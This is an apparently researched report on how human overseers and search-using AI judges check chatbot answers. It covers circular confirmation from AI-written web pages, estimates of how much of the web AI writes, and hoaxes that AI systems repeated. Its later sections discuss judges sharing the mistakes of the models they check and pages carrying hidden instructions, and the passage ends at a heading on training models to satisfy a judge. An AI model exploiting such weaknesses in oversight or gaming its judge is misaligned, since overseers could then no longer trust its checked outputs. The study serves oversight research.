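In the first section's example, finding a supporting page raised an overseer's confidence from 75% to only 82%, because most false claims had supporting pages too. Suppose the overseer counts a page only after checking who runs it, and finds acceptable support for 70% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Finding support would then raise confidence to about 95%, and finding none would lower it to 50%. These figures are invented, but they show why it can be worth rejecting some support for true claims in order to remove most of the support for false ones.

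The browser logs from Aslett and colleagues' study 5 fit this explanation, since false beliefs rose mainly among people who saw unreliable sites. But seeing only reliable sites didn't seem to correct anyone's beliefs. Vetting sources may therefore do more to prevent new errors than to fix existing ones.

Learning to vet sources may not be the only training that helps. In the German trial, people who learned to search for evidence about a claim also showed no sign of getting worse at judging claims. Perhaps any decent instruction in searching prevents the harm, or perhaps the claims in that trial were easier to check. A direct test would compare how well trained searchers and people simply told to search judge the same new claims.

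Judging claims by their source can also lead people to reject true ones. Panizza and colleagues' first experiment included two posts about the same valid research, one from BBC News and one from the Daily Mail, a tabloid that few participants trusted. Participants called the research valid 91% of the time for the BBC post and 77% of the time for the Daily Mail post. When a claim comes from a poor source, it is better for an overseer to look for the same claim elsewhere than to treat the source as proof that it is false.

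### What changes with an AI's answer

The trials described here taught people to judge websites, social media posts and news, so applying their results to chatbots is an extrapolation. Looking up who made the chatbot might tell an overseer how often the model is right on average, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. So the overseer has to apply the method to the sources the chatbot cites, and to every unfamiliar page that turns up in the check.

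A list of citations can give false reassurance, as the College's references did for some of the historians. Most of those references were to real journal articles, but that didn't make the College a reliable guide to bullying. A chatbot can also cite an excellent source that doesn't support its sentence. The overseer needs to check both who published the source and what it says.

If the answer has no citations, the overseer has to find sources independently. Click restraint is especially useful here because the first result may only match the wording of the AI's claim. Asking the chatbot whether its own source is trustworthy is a poor substitute for leaving the page. As with reading a website's "About" page, the overseer is still relying on the thing they are trying to check. Outside pages don't fully solve this problem if an AI wrote them.

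Even perfect vetting wouldn't catch every kind of error. It would miss the wrong answer in the earlier contract-law example, because reputable legal sites would confirm the rules the AI stated. For the same reason, lateral reading might not have helped many of Recchia and colleagues' participants much.

Lateral reading also takes time. The fact-checkers took nearly three and a half minutes on average to identify the firm behind minimumwage.com. The chatbot answers in Niwa and colleagues' benchmark contained about 11 claims each. If every claim rested on a different unfamiliar site that was equally hard to investigate, vetting the sites would take close to 40 minutes per answer. Most answers would take less time because some sites are well known and one source may support several claims. But a rater with only a few minutes would have to choose which claims to check, and would usually do better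 to investigate the source for the claim that answers the question than to confirm several minor details.

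## How does AI-written web content make the check circular?

A web check helps only if it finds an independent source, meaning one that didn't get the claim from the AI being checked or from the same place that AI did. If a supporting page traces back to the AI, or to a source they share, the confirmation is circular. The page might well have agreed with the answer even if the answer were wrong.

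AI now writes or edits a large share of new web pages, and search engines increasingly answer questions with their own AI-generated text. Both trends make circular confirmation more likely. Nobody has measured how often it happens to overseers, because studies so far have measured whether AI produced a page's wording, not where the page's claims came from.

### How a claim finds its way back

In the simplest case, a model makes a mistake, someone publishes it, and a search engine returns it. In September 2023, Ars Technica reported that Google was displaying the claim that an egg can be melted above its ordinary results. The claim came from an AI-written answer on the question-and-answer site Quora. Someone who heard the same claim from a chatbot and looked it up would have found apparent confirmation.

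The AI and the page can also draw on the same source without either copying the other. Suppose a hobby site gives the wrong date for a battle. A model learns the date from that site in training, and a travel blogger copies it. An overseer who checks the model's answer then finds the blog, which appears to confirm it. This could happen even if people had written every page on the web, and it is most likely in a data void, where few other pages on the topic exist.

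Search engines sometimes show an AI search answer, which is text written by a language model, in or in place of the search results. Google's answers come from its Gemini models, so an overseer who checks a Gemini answer on Google may read a second answer from the same family of models before reaching any web page. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, around half of the searches returned an AI-generated response.

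An AI agent that can search the web and publish pages could create a page that it or another system later finds and treats as outside evidence.

These routes can combine. In March 2023, The Verge reported that someone had joked in an online forum that Google had shut down its chatbot, Bard. Bard then told a user the same thing, a news site wrote about the exchange, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot cited the news article as evidence that Bard had been shut down. An overseer who opened Bing's citation would have found a real article on a news site.

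### How much of the web does AI write?

Researchers estimate how much web content is AI-written by running AI-detection software on samples of web pages. The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was growing by about 8 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025.

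Detectors flag some human writing as AI-written and miss some AI writing, so Visokay and colleagues corrected for both errors. They assumed that almost no web text from before 2022 was AI-written and counted any page the detectors flagged from that period as a false alarm. Their main detector flagged 4.5% of pre-2022 English pages and 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mixed English with another language. They estimated how much AI text the detectors missed using collections of text whose authorship was known.

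In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI writing in 10% of 10,000 English pages sampled from the same archive in July 2026. This is much lower than Visokay and colleagues' figure of 33% for English pages.

Both teams used the same free detector, made by the company Pangram, but in different ways. Pew Research Center, which published the lower estimate, used a stricter setting that flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and it didn't correct for the AI text that setting missed. Visokay's team counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, after removing menus and other repeated material. These choices probably explain much of the gap, though it's unclear how much each one matters.

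AI-written pages make up a larger share of new pages than of the whole web, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages from the Internet Archive and ran Pangram's commercial detector on the longest paragraph of each. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew's figure for pages dated after ChatGPT's release was also 35%, but only 10% to 15% of the pages it studied had a date.

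Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives the highest estimate. The company, a marketing agency that helps businesses get found online, averaged the results of three detectors and found that AI had written most of the text in about half of new English articles. That share has been flat since early 2025. Articles are only one kind of web page, and companies probably have more reason to use AI for them than for other pages.

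### How much of it reaches a searcher?

An overseer sees only what a search engine returns. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, the agency Graphite searched Google for more than 31,000 phrases in June 2025 and classified 14% of the articles on the first two pages of results as AI-written. Among articles ranked first, the share was only 7%.

Bing seems to have filtered less. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025. It classified whole sites by testing 15 pages from each, because a detector that errs on single pages can still be right about a site. AI had written most of the informational text on 13.6% of the sites. These sites ranked barely lower than the rest (median position 12, compared with 11), and at least one appeared in the top ten results for 44% of the searches.

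In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) and extracted the text of about 19,000 of the pages the tools cited. A detector classed 16% of these pages as AI-generated, with the share ranging from 7% for ChatGPT to 28% for Copilot.

| Sample | Date | Share classed as AI-written |
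|---|---|---|
| All web pages (Visokay and colleagues) | August 2026 | 24% |
| English web pages (Bestvater and colleagues) | July 2026 | 10% |
| English pages dated after ChatGPT's release (Bestvater and colleagues) | July 2026 | 35% |
| New websites (Dolezal and colleagues) | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| New English articles (Graphite) | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Articles in Google results (Graphite) | June 2025 | 14% |
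| Sites in Bing results for how-to searches (He and Govindan) | 2025 | 14% |
| Pages cited by four AI search tools (Allaham and Diakopoulos) | Published May 2026 | 16% |

Some parts of the web contain much less AI text than others. In August 2026, according to Visokay and colleagues, the share was about 6% on .gov and .edu sites and 30% on .com sites. It was 12% on the few hundred most central domains, measured by incoming links, and 27.5% on the least central ones. A searcher is therefore less likely to be reading AI text on a government site than on an obscure business blog. Wikipedia, where the fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study often went first, also contains some AI text. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) found that detectors flagged over 5% of newly created English articles, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of older ones.

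### Several sites, one owner

Pages on different websites can come from the same publisher. He and Govindan found 18 mostly AI-written sites whose advertising income went into one account. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the sites had published more than 290,000 posts. Another 32 sites looked identical and ran on the same code. An overseer who found the same claim on three sites from one of these groups could easily mistake them for three independent sources.

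Lateral reading might expose an invented author, but it can also mislead when a domain has changed hands. CGS.org once belonged to a non-profit, the Center for Governmental Studies, and later hosted generic AI-written posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Someone who looked up the address might find old references to the non-profit and trust the new posts. This may not be unusual, since a third of the mostly AI-written sites in Bing's results that existed before 2023 had been nearly empty or dormant before ChatGPT.

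### Can an overseer tell which pages to discount?

AI-text detectors are more reliable for estimating totals than for judging single pages, so running a suspicious page through one may not prevent circular confirmation. In Graphite's own tests, three commercial detectors missed less than 2% of AI-written articles on average and wrongly flagged less than 2% of older articles. The AI-written articles in those tests came straight from a model. Allaham and Diakopoulos tried two of the same detectors on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and each missed about 30%. People may have edited or written some of those articles, so the true miss rate could be lower.

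Free detectors also work less well on text from newer models. He and Govindan generated test sites with several models released in 2026, and their method missed every site made by two of them, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector caught all the new test sites made with the website builder Wix, which the free detector had missed. They therefore treat their estimates as minimums. If studies that use free detectors find a flat or falling share of AI text, the reason could be that AI text has become harder to detect.

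Even a perfect detector would show only whether a chatbot worded a page, not whether it supplied the claims. If a doctor writes a page from experience and has a chatbot tidy up the prose, a detector might flag it even though its claims are independent of the chatbot. The detector would pass a page that a blogger wrote by hand using facts from a chatbot, although that page is worthless for checking the chatbot. The percentages in the table are therefore not estimates of how often a check is circular, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

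A page from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 almost certainly didn't copy a chatbot, although a chatbot may have learned from the page.

### Do AI search answers match their sources?

An AI search answer usually comes with links, so an overseer might hope to treat it as a summary of independent pages. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about 2,100 medical, economic and general questions and had it support its claims with YouTube videos, which produced 11,943 claim-video pairs. Three language models from different companies then judged whether each video's transcript, title or description supported the claim.

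Between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims lacked support, depending on how strict the judge was. People who checked about 200 of the claims agreed with the judges 80% to 95% of the time. The judges didn't see the pictures, so they may have counted some claims as unsupported when the support was in a chart or an on-screen caption.

Few of the unsupported claims contradicted the video. More often they overstated it or added a precise detail that it didn't contain. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello think these details probably came from what the model had learned in training. If so, the confirmation is circular and especially hard to notice, because the link leads to a real video by a real person, but a detail such as a percentage comes from the model. An overseer who doesn't open the link would wrongly credit that detail to the video. Checking a long video is laborious, though a searchable transcript makes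 it easier to look for a specific name or number. Claims that shared fewer words with the video were more likely to be unsupported.

A 2023 audit cited in the video study found a similar problem in text answers. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in AI search answers. Those systems are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the sites cited in Google's AI answers were on average more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. About 30% of the cited sites didn't appear on that first page, so evidence about what ranks well in Google doesn't fully apply to the sources of its AI answers. The study also found that AI answers appeared for 65% of searches phrased as questions, but only 9.5% of others. Searching with a question is often better than pasting in the AI's claim, but an overseer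 who does so is also more likely to get another AI's answer.

Other work suggests that Google's AI answers may favour AI-written pages. *User First Intelligence* (2026) reports that Kakimov and colleagues studied searches on subjects such as health and money, where bad information can do serious harm. They found that Google's AI answers cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even after accounting for how highly each page ranked. If this holds more widely, ranking AI-written pages lower would do less to protect people who read only the AI answer.

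*RAG Collapse* (2026) describes simulations in which AI systems' responses "collapse" as the systems increasingly retrieve articles they wrote themselves. It isn't clear how well existing safeguards would prevent this on the real web.

### Links make people trust an answer even when they don't work

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers to questions about topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules, and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some saw the text presented as AI search output, and others saw the same text as traditional search results. People trusted it less when they thought it came from AI.

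Adding reference links to the AI answers raised trust about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid, and the effect was larger among people with less education. Highlighting passages to show how sure the AI was lowered trust, even when some of the highlighting signalled high confidence.

The experiment measured trust, not accuracy, and participants had no particular duty to check anything. A paid rater would presumably open more links than they did, but ordinary users rarely open them. *User First Intelligence* cites 2025 research in which people clicked a link inside an AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. The presence of a link therefore seems to matter more to most readers than what it leads to.

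AI summaries can also change what people think about a subject. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes in the direction they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, though this was clear only for summaries that stressed harms.

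Together, these experiments suggest that when overseers use a search engine to get a second opinion, the AI summary at the top can shift their view before they read anything else, and its links can reassure them even if they don't open any. Neither experiment tested people checking another AI's answer, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown.

### Invented claims that AI systems repeated

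Several people have published false claims to see whether AI systems would repeat them. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described writing an article on his personal website that ranked technology reporters by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first and cited a championship that didn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The tools usually linked to his article but rarely mentioned that it was the only source.

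Nature reported in 2026 that researchers led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg had invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and posted two fake papers about it in 2024. The papers contained obvious jokes and stated that they were made up. Chatbots, including Copilot and Gemini, nevertheless described the condition as real. Other researchers later cited one of the fake papers in a journal article, which the journal retracted.

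That last step matters most for checking because, before the retraction, an overseer who looked up a chatbot's claim about bixonimania could have found a genuine journal article that mentioned it. Authors, reviewers and editors had apparently all worked on the article, but its only evidence for the condition was the original hoax.

These tests all used made-up subjects that no other page covered. They show that a single page can be enough to make AI systems repeat a false claim in a data void, but not how easily someone could do the same with a well-documented subject. Successful hoaxes also get more attention than failed ones, so we can infer little from a handful of cases about how often such attempts work.

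### Did propagandists target chatbots, or fill a gap?

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, is a larger example. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. NewsGuard and others argued that the network was deliberately flooding the web with text for AI systems to absorb, which is known as "LLM grooming". The network published millions of articles a year but attracted few human readers, which suggests that persuading people directly was not its main aim.

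Alyukov and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok about such stories. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Most of these references were in answers to narrow questions about topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered. They concluded that a lack of other sources explained the citations better than successful manipulation did.

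The two percentages aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network had pushed, and some of its prompts assumed the story was true or asked for help spreading it. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it will produce a higher figure than ordinary questions would. Alyukov and colleagues call their own audit small, and chatbots change often enough that either result could soon be out of date.

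The explanations could also both be true. The network's owners may well want to influence chatbots, even if their articles get through only where no reliable source has covered the subject. Neither audit can establish the owners' intentions, since both looked only at what the chatbots produced. The low rates that Alyukov and colleagues found are evidence against the stronger claim that flooding the web has made chatbots generally repeat Kremlin propaganda.

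Either way, if a chatbot learned a claim from one of these sites, an overseer who searches for the claim may find other sites in the network, all carrying the same article. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. Blocking known propaganda sites would help against this network, but someone else could still fill the gaps.

### Why three pages can be worth only one

Bayes' rule shows how much circular confirmation can distort a check. Take the earlier example, in which the AI is right 75% of the time and a supporting page has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The odds that an answer is right start at 3 to 1. If the overseer finds three supporting pages that are independent of one another, each multiplies the odds by 1.5:

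3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 10.1

Odds of 10.1 to 1 are a probability of about 91%. But if two of the pages copied the third, they would have agreed with it whether or not the claim was true. Their likelihood ratio is 1, and only the original page counts:

3 × 1.5 × 1 × 1 = 4.5

The probability is about 82%, the same as for one page. If the claim on all three pages came from the AI itself, they add no evidence and the probability stays at 75%.

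| What the overseer finds | Justified confidence that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| Three pages that copied the AI's answer | 75% |
| One independent page | 82% |
| Three copies of one independent page | 82% |
| Three independent pages | 91% |

In the earlier example, 825 of 1,000 answers had a supporting page, and 150 of those answers were wrong. Suppose each supporting page also had two copies. An overseer who counted the copies as separate evidence would expect about 74 of the 825 answers to be wrong, roughly half the real number.

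Overseers usually can't tell whether pages are independent. If they think it equally likely that the three pages are independent or that two of them are copies, their confidence should be about 86%. (This uses the earlier assumption that 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones have a supporting page.)

AI-written pages can also make the first supporting page an overseer finds weaker evidence. Suppose people keep publishing chatbots' mistakes until 75% of false claims have a supporting page, up from 60%. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and finding a page raises confidence from 75% to only 78%. An overseer who learned to search before this happened would have no obvious sign that the evidence had become weaker.

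People seem to be poor at this kind of adjustment. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, compared people who read several reports based on different original sources with people who read several reports based on the same one. Across four experiments, both groups were about equally confident in the conclusion, even when people had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

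The people in these experiments had some reason to give weight to repetition, because a second reporter may have checked a claim before repeating it. That reason is weaker for a site that publishes thousands of AI-written posts, because probably nobody checked them. Such sites may also omit the source of a claim, so even a careful reader may not be able to tell that two pages share a source.

### What if AI-written pages are mostly right?

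Dolezal and colleagues found that the share of web pages' factual claims that human checkers refuted didn't rise as AI text became more common. They had a language model pick out the claims from each month's sample of pages, and paid 50 people to check them by searching the web. However, 75% of Americans surveyed believed that AI was making false information more frequent.

This result is reassuring but fairly weak. The researchers compared monthly totals and didn't test whether AI-written pages contained more errors than human-written ones. Like the overseers this evidence concerns, their checkers had no special expertise and searched the web for support, so they may have marked a false claim as true if it had spread to several sites. Their instructions to use established sources would have reduced this problem but not removed it.

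Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, offer stronger support for the optimistic view. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten real web pages from Google and had a small model combine information from them into 20 articles, as a low-cost content site might. The AI-written articles contained the right answer more often than the original pages (67% compared with 52%). When AI articles made up two-thirds of the available pages, they took up about 80% of the top ten search results, yet an AI system that answered questions from those results stayed about as accurate as before.

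That outcome is good for someone who wants an answer, but less good for someone who wants to check one. All 20 articles came from the same ten pages, so a reader who finds eight of them in agreement may have eight versions of a single original. An AI-written page also helps catch mistakes only if it tends to be right when the AI being checked is wrong. The average page's accuracy doesn't measure that, and models often share errors.

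The other hope is that search engines will filter out bad AI pages. In a second simulation, Yu and colleagues had the model write articles with deliberately false details. When these articles made up two-thirds of the pages, a traditional ranking method based on matching words gave them 19% of the top ten places. A language model that ranked the pages kept nearly all of the false articles out of the top ten. However, the same small model wrote the false articles and ranked the pages, and it may be better at detecting false details it was told to insert than its own mistakes.

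The evidence on whether real search engines filter out AI-written text is mixed. Graphite's figures suggest that Google filters it fairly strongly, since AI wrote about half of new articles in 2025 but only 7% of top results. Part of that gap may be because search results include many older articles, from before AI text was common. Bing's results showed little sign of filtering. Both studies used searches from 2025.

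Even a strong filter can't help when no reliable page covers an obscure claim, because the top result may still copy a chatbot's mistake. Overseers who check specialised AI answers probably face more of these claims than ordinary searchers do.

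## Do AI judges that search the web avoid these errors?

AI judges avoid some of these errors. A good one can be more accurate than a typical paid rater, and it can run many searches for every answer. But it reads the same web pages as everyone else and may share the mistakes of the model it is judging. If developers train a model on the judge's ratings, the model can also learn to score well without becoming more useful.

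### How a search-using judge works

The best-known early design is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. A language model splits an answer into single facts and rewrites each one so it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It drops facts that aren't relevant to the question and searches Google for the rest, with up to five rounds per fact. It then decides whether the results support each fact.

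The AI judge that Jain and colleagues built works in much the same way. In their sample output, the judge checks a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. It splits the sentence into the claims that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of what people need each day. One search finds that adults need 40 mg a day, and another finds that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. The judge rates both claims accurate, so it rates the sentence accurate too.

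Judges combine their ratings in different ways. Jain and colleagues' judge passes a sentence only if every claim in it is accurate. VeriScore, a successor to SAFE, gives a whole answer a score based on two numbers:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

recall = supported claims ÷ K (but never more than 1)

K is the number of correct claims a good answer should contain. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. Suppose K is 20. An answer with 10 claims, 8 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4, so it scores 0.53. An answer with 20 claims, 14 supported, scores 0.70. The longer answer scores higher even though it has six unsupported claims and the shorter one has two.

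Scoring claims separately can also hide the most important error. The earlier contract-law answer gave three true reasons for a false conclusion. A judge that rated all four statements correctly would give the answer 75% precision, but anyone who relied on its conclusion would be misled.

Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. They reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. SAFE was more than 20 times cheaper than the annotators. But it ran on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

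Researchers still use SAFE, and *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reran it with GPT-5.4. But many have moved to VeriScore, partly because SAFE is expensive, which is the reason *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives. VeriScore extracts only claims that a search could verify, and it reads the surrounding sentences as it extracts them, so it doesn't need the rewriting step. Newer designs search less. *EAVer* (2026) describes a single trained agent that groups related claims, reuses evidence and searches only for claims it isn't confident about. Skipping the other searches saves money, but it means that claims the agent is confidently wrong about aren't checked against outside sources.

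### An AI judge against human raters

Jain and colleagues' study is the most detailed comparison between people and an AI judge that searches the web. It used 1,918 sentences that Gemini wrote in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers voted on the correct label for each sentence.

Jain and colleagues built the judge by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks written by people. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The judge's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence would be 61%.

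The AI judge was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it did worse than a majority vote of the human raters. The researchers therefore tried using the human vote for those sentences and the judge's verdict for the rest.

| Who decides | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 unsure cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
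| Human majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people deciding the unsure cases | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI found | 91.3% | 84.5% |

(An appendix to the paper gives the human majority vote on all the sentences as 84.7%, which is still below the AI's score.)

Having people judge the 280 sentences the AI was unsure about improved overall accuracy, but even perfect human judgments would have raised it to only about 93%. The percentages imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of those were among the 280. The AI was more confident about the other 125 or so, so no human rater would have seen them.

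The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones. This is a fairly small concern because a range of cutoffs would have given similar results.

### What people should see of the AI's work

In separate experiments, Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of showing raters the AI's work, each with one group of raters. A tenth group had no help. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one group. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 unsure cases.

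| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45%* | 69.8% |

*Calculated from the other figures in the row.

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Raters relied on them too much, despite a warning that the verdict could be wrong. Showing only search results and quotes helped when the AI was right, didn't hurt when it was wrong, and was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. An AI can misread good pages and reach a wrong verdict, so a rater who sees only the pages may still reach the right answer.

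The quotes seem to have mattered more than the list of results. Raters who saw only search results did about as well as those with no help (68.7%). Raters who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts didn't rely too much on the AI, but they scored only 64.9%, perhaps because they had so much text to read.

Paying people a bonus for accuracy didn't stop them from over-relying on the AI's verdicts. But among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences the AI had got wrong.

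Showing evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice. In a later round, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the unsure cases, search results and quotes no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered it from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Practice may also explain part of the 91.3% result, because people who had taken part before could join that experiment. In the later round, combining AI with unaided people reached 90.3%, and adding evidence raised it only to 90.5%. Letting people decide the uncertain cases therefore looks like a more dependable improvement than any particular kind of AI help.

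All these figures come from an old model. A current model would probably be a better judge, and people might add less or help in different cases.

### Can the judge tell which pages to trust?

Running a judge many times reduces random mistakes but doesn't help if every run finds the same misleading page. Even 50 runs could then all agree on the wrong verdict, and the judge would report high confidence in it, which would resemble entrenchment in a person.

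*SafeSearch* (2025) tested how search-using models respond to unreliable pages, including pages with misinformation or hidden instructions. In the worst case, 90.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's responses were bad in the way the test was designed to detect. Reminding models that pages might be unreliable did little to help. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, and the test had models answer users' requests rather than judge outputs, so a current judge told to assess evidence might do much better.

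A judge's verdicts also depend heavily on which sources it uses. In the October 2026 study *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues had VeriScore check claims in AI-written biographies by searching the web. They then checked the claims again using only the subject's Wikipedia article. The share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web search had supported.

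The other three-fifths of the claims VeriScore accepted rested on pages outside Wikipedia, which vary more in quality. Those claims could still be true, because a Wikipedia article leaves out many true details about a person's life.

### When the judge and the model make the same mistakes

A judge is most useful if it tends to be right when the model is wrong. But an AI judge and the model it checks may share a false belief because they learned from the same text. This is a form of circular confirmation, and it can happen even if different companies made the two models.

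Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. They adjusted for each model's accuracy, because two very accurate models often agree just by both being right, which would exaggerate how alike they are. They found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes.

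Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

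For example, suppose two chatbots each answer 75% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would choose the same wrong option on only about 2% of questions, and an answer they agreed on would be right 96% of the time.

Now suppose the chatbots tend to find the same questions hard, so that both are wrong on 15% of them. If they also choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, they agree on a wrong answer to 9% of the questions. When they agree, their answer is then right only 88% of the time, and the likelihood ratio of their agreement falls from 9 to about 2.4. Disagreement is still a useful warning, since the first chatbot's answer is right only 38% of the time when the second chatbot disagrees.

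Neither study tested judges that search the web, and it's unclear which way searching would change the result. A judge that finds a good page can correct a mistake that it and the model being judged both learned in training. But if that model also searched, both may have read the same bad page. A judge from a different company helps more with mistakes learned in training than with mistakes on the web, since both models might use the same search engine.

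People seem to make partly different mistakes from AI, which is why they could improve on the AI judge's answers when it was unsure in Jain and colleagues' study. Their mistakes still overlapped somewhat with the AI's. Raters without help were right on 71.3% of the unsure cases that the AI got right, and on 61.5% of those it got wrong.

### Checking one chatbot with another

Some people already use a second chatbot as an informal judge. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 Reddit posts in which people described using AI for their own legal problems. The posts date from January 2023 to January 2026, and 90% mentioned ChatGPT.

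Fifteen of the posters (9.8%) had asked several chatbots the same question and compared the answers. One described making the models "argue with each other" to expose errors and omissions. Only 17.3% of the posts mentioned any independent check, whether with another chatbot, an authoritative source or a professional. Separately, about 20% asked other Reddit users to assess what the AI had written.

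People may have checked more often than they reported. The study also didn't measure whether comparing chatbots led to better decisions. Reports of good outcomes far outnumbered reports of bad ones, but people are probably more likely to post about successes, and Owens and colleagues couldn't verify the outcomes.

Comparing chatbots' answers should work well for catching random inventions, because if one chatbot makes up a court case, another is unlikely to make up the same one. It should work less well on a misunderstanding of the law that is common online, or on a local rule that few pages explain. Earlier research cited by Owens and colleagues found that language models do much better on prominent, often-cited courts than on obscure ones, so two chatbots may do badly on the same questions.

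### Detailed explanations can make a judge reject good work

AI agents often submit their work with an account of the steps they took. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, these accounts made some human reviewers too trusting, and they could do the same to AI judges. But *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in some AI judges.

The researchers had five AI models judge 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant to a user with several requirements. Half of the recommendations met every requirement and half broke one. The judges also saw customer reviews, and when a recommendation broke a requirement, one of the reviews always revealed it. The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same and changed only the assistant's account of its work. This ranged from no account to a long one in which the assistant claimed to have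 double-checked the requirement that the recommendation broke.

The judges rejected more than 99% of the bad recommendations, whatever the account said. But as the accounts became more detailed, the judges also rejected more of the good recommendations, on average 60%, up from 39%. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next rose from 58% to 96%. Two other open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also became stricter, but two Claude models showed no clear change.

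Many of the errors arose because the judges couldn't tell which restaurant each review was about. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues labelled the reviews by restaurant, Qwen3-Next's rate of wrong rejections for the longest account fell from 96% to 65%, but the rate still rose with the amount of detail. A longer account contains more statements to confirm, and some judges treated anything the reviews didn't confirm as a reason to reject.

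Qwen3-Next's confidence scores were also no use for identifying its mistakes. They averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it accepted one. A system that sent only low-confidence verdicts to people would have missed nearly all of the mistaken rejections.

The judges in this experiment didn't search the web and were always given the evidence against each bad recommendation. A judge that has to find such evidence itself might miss it, and a confident account could then persuade it more easily. The experiment does show that judges can make too many false rejections as well as too many false acceptances, so anyone testing a judge should measure both.

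### Training a model to satisfy the judge

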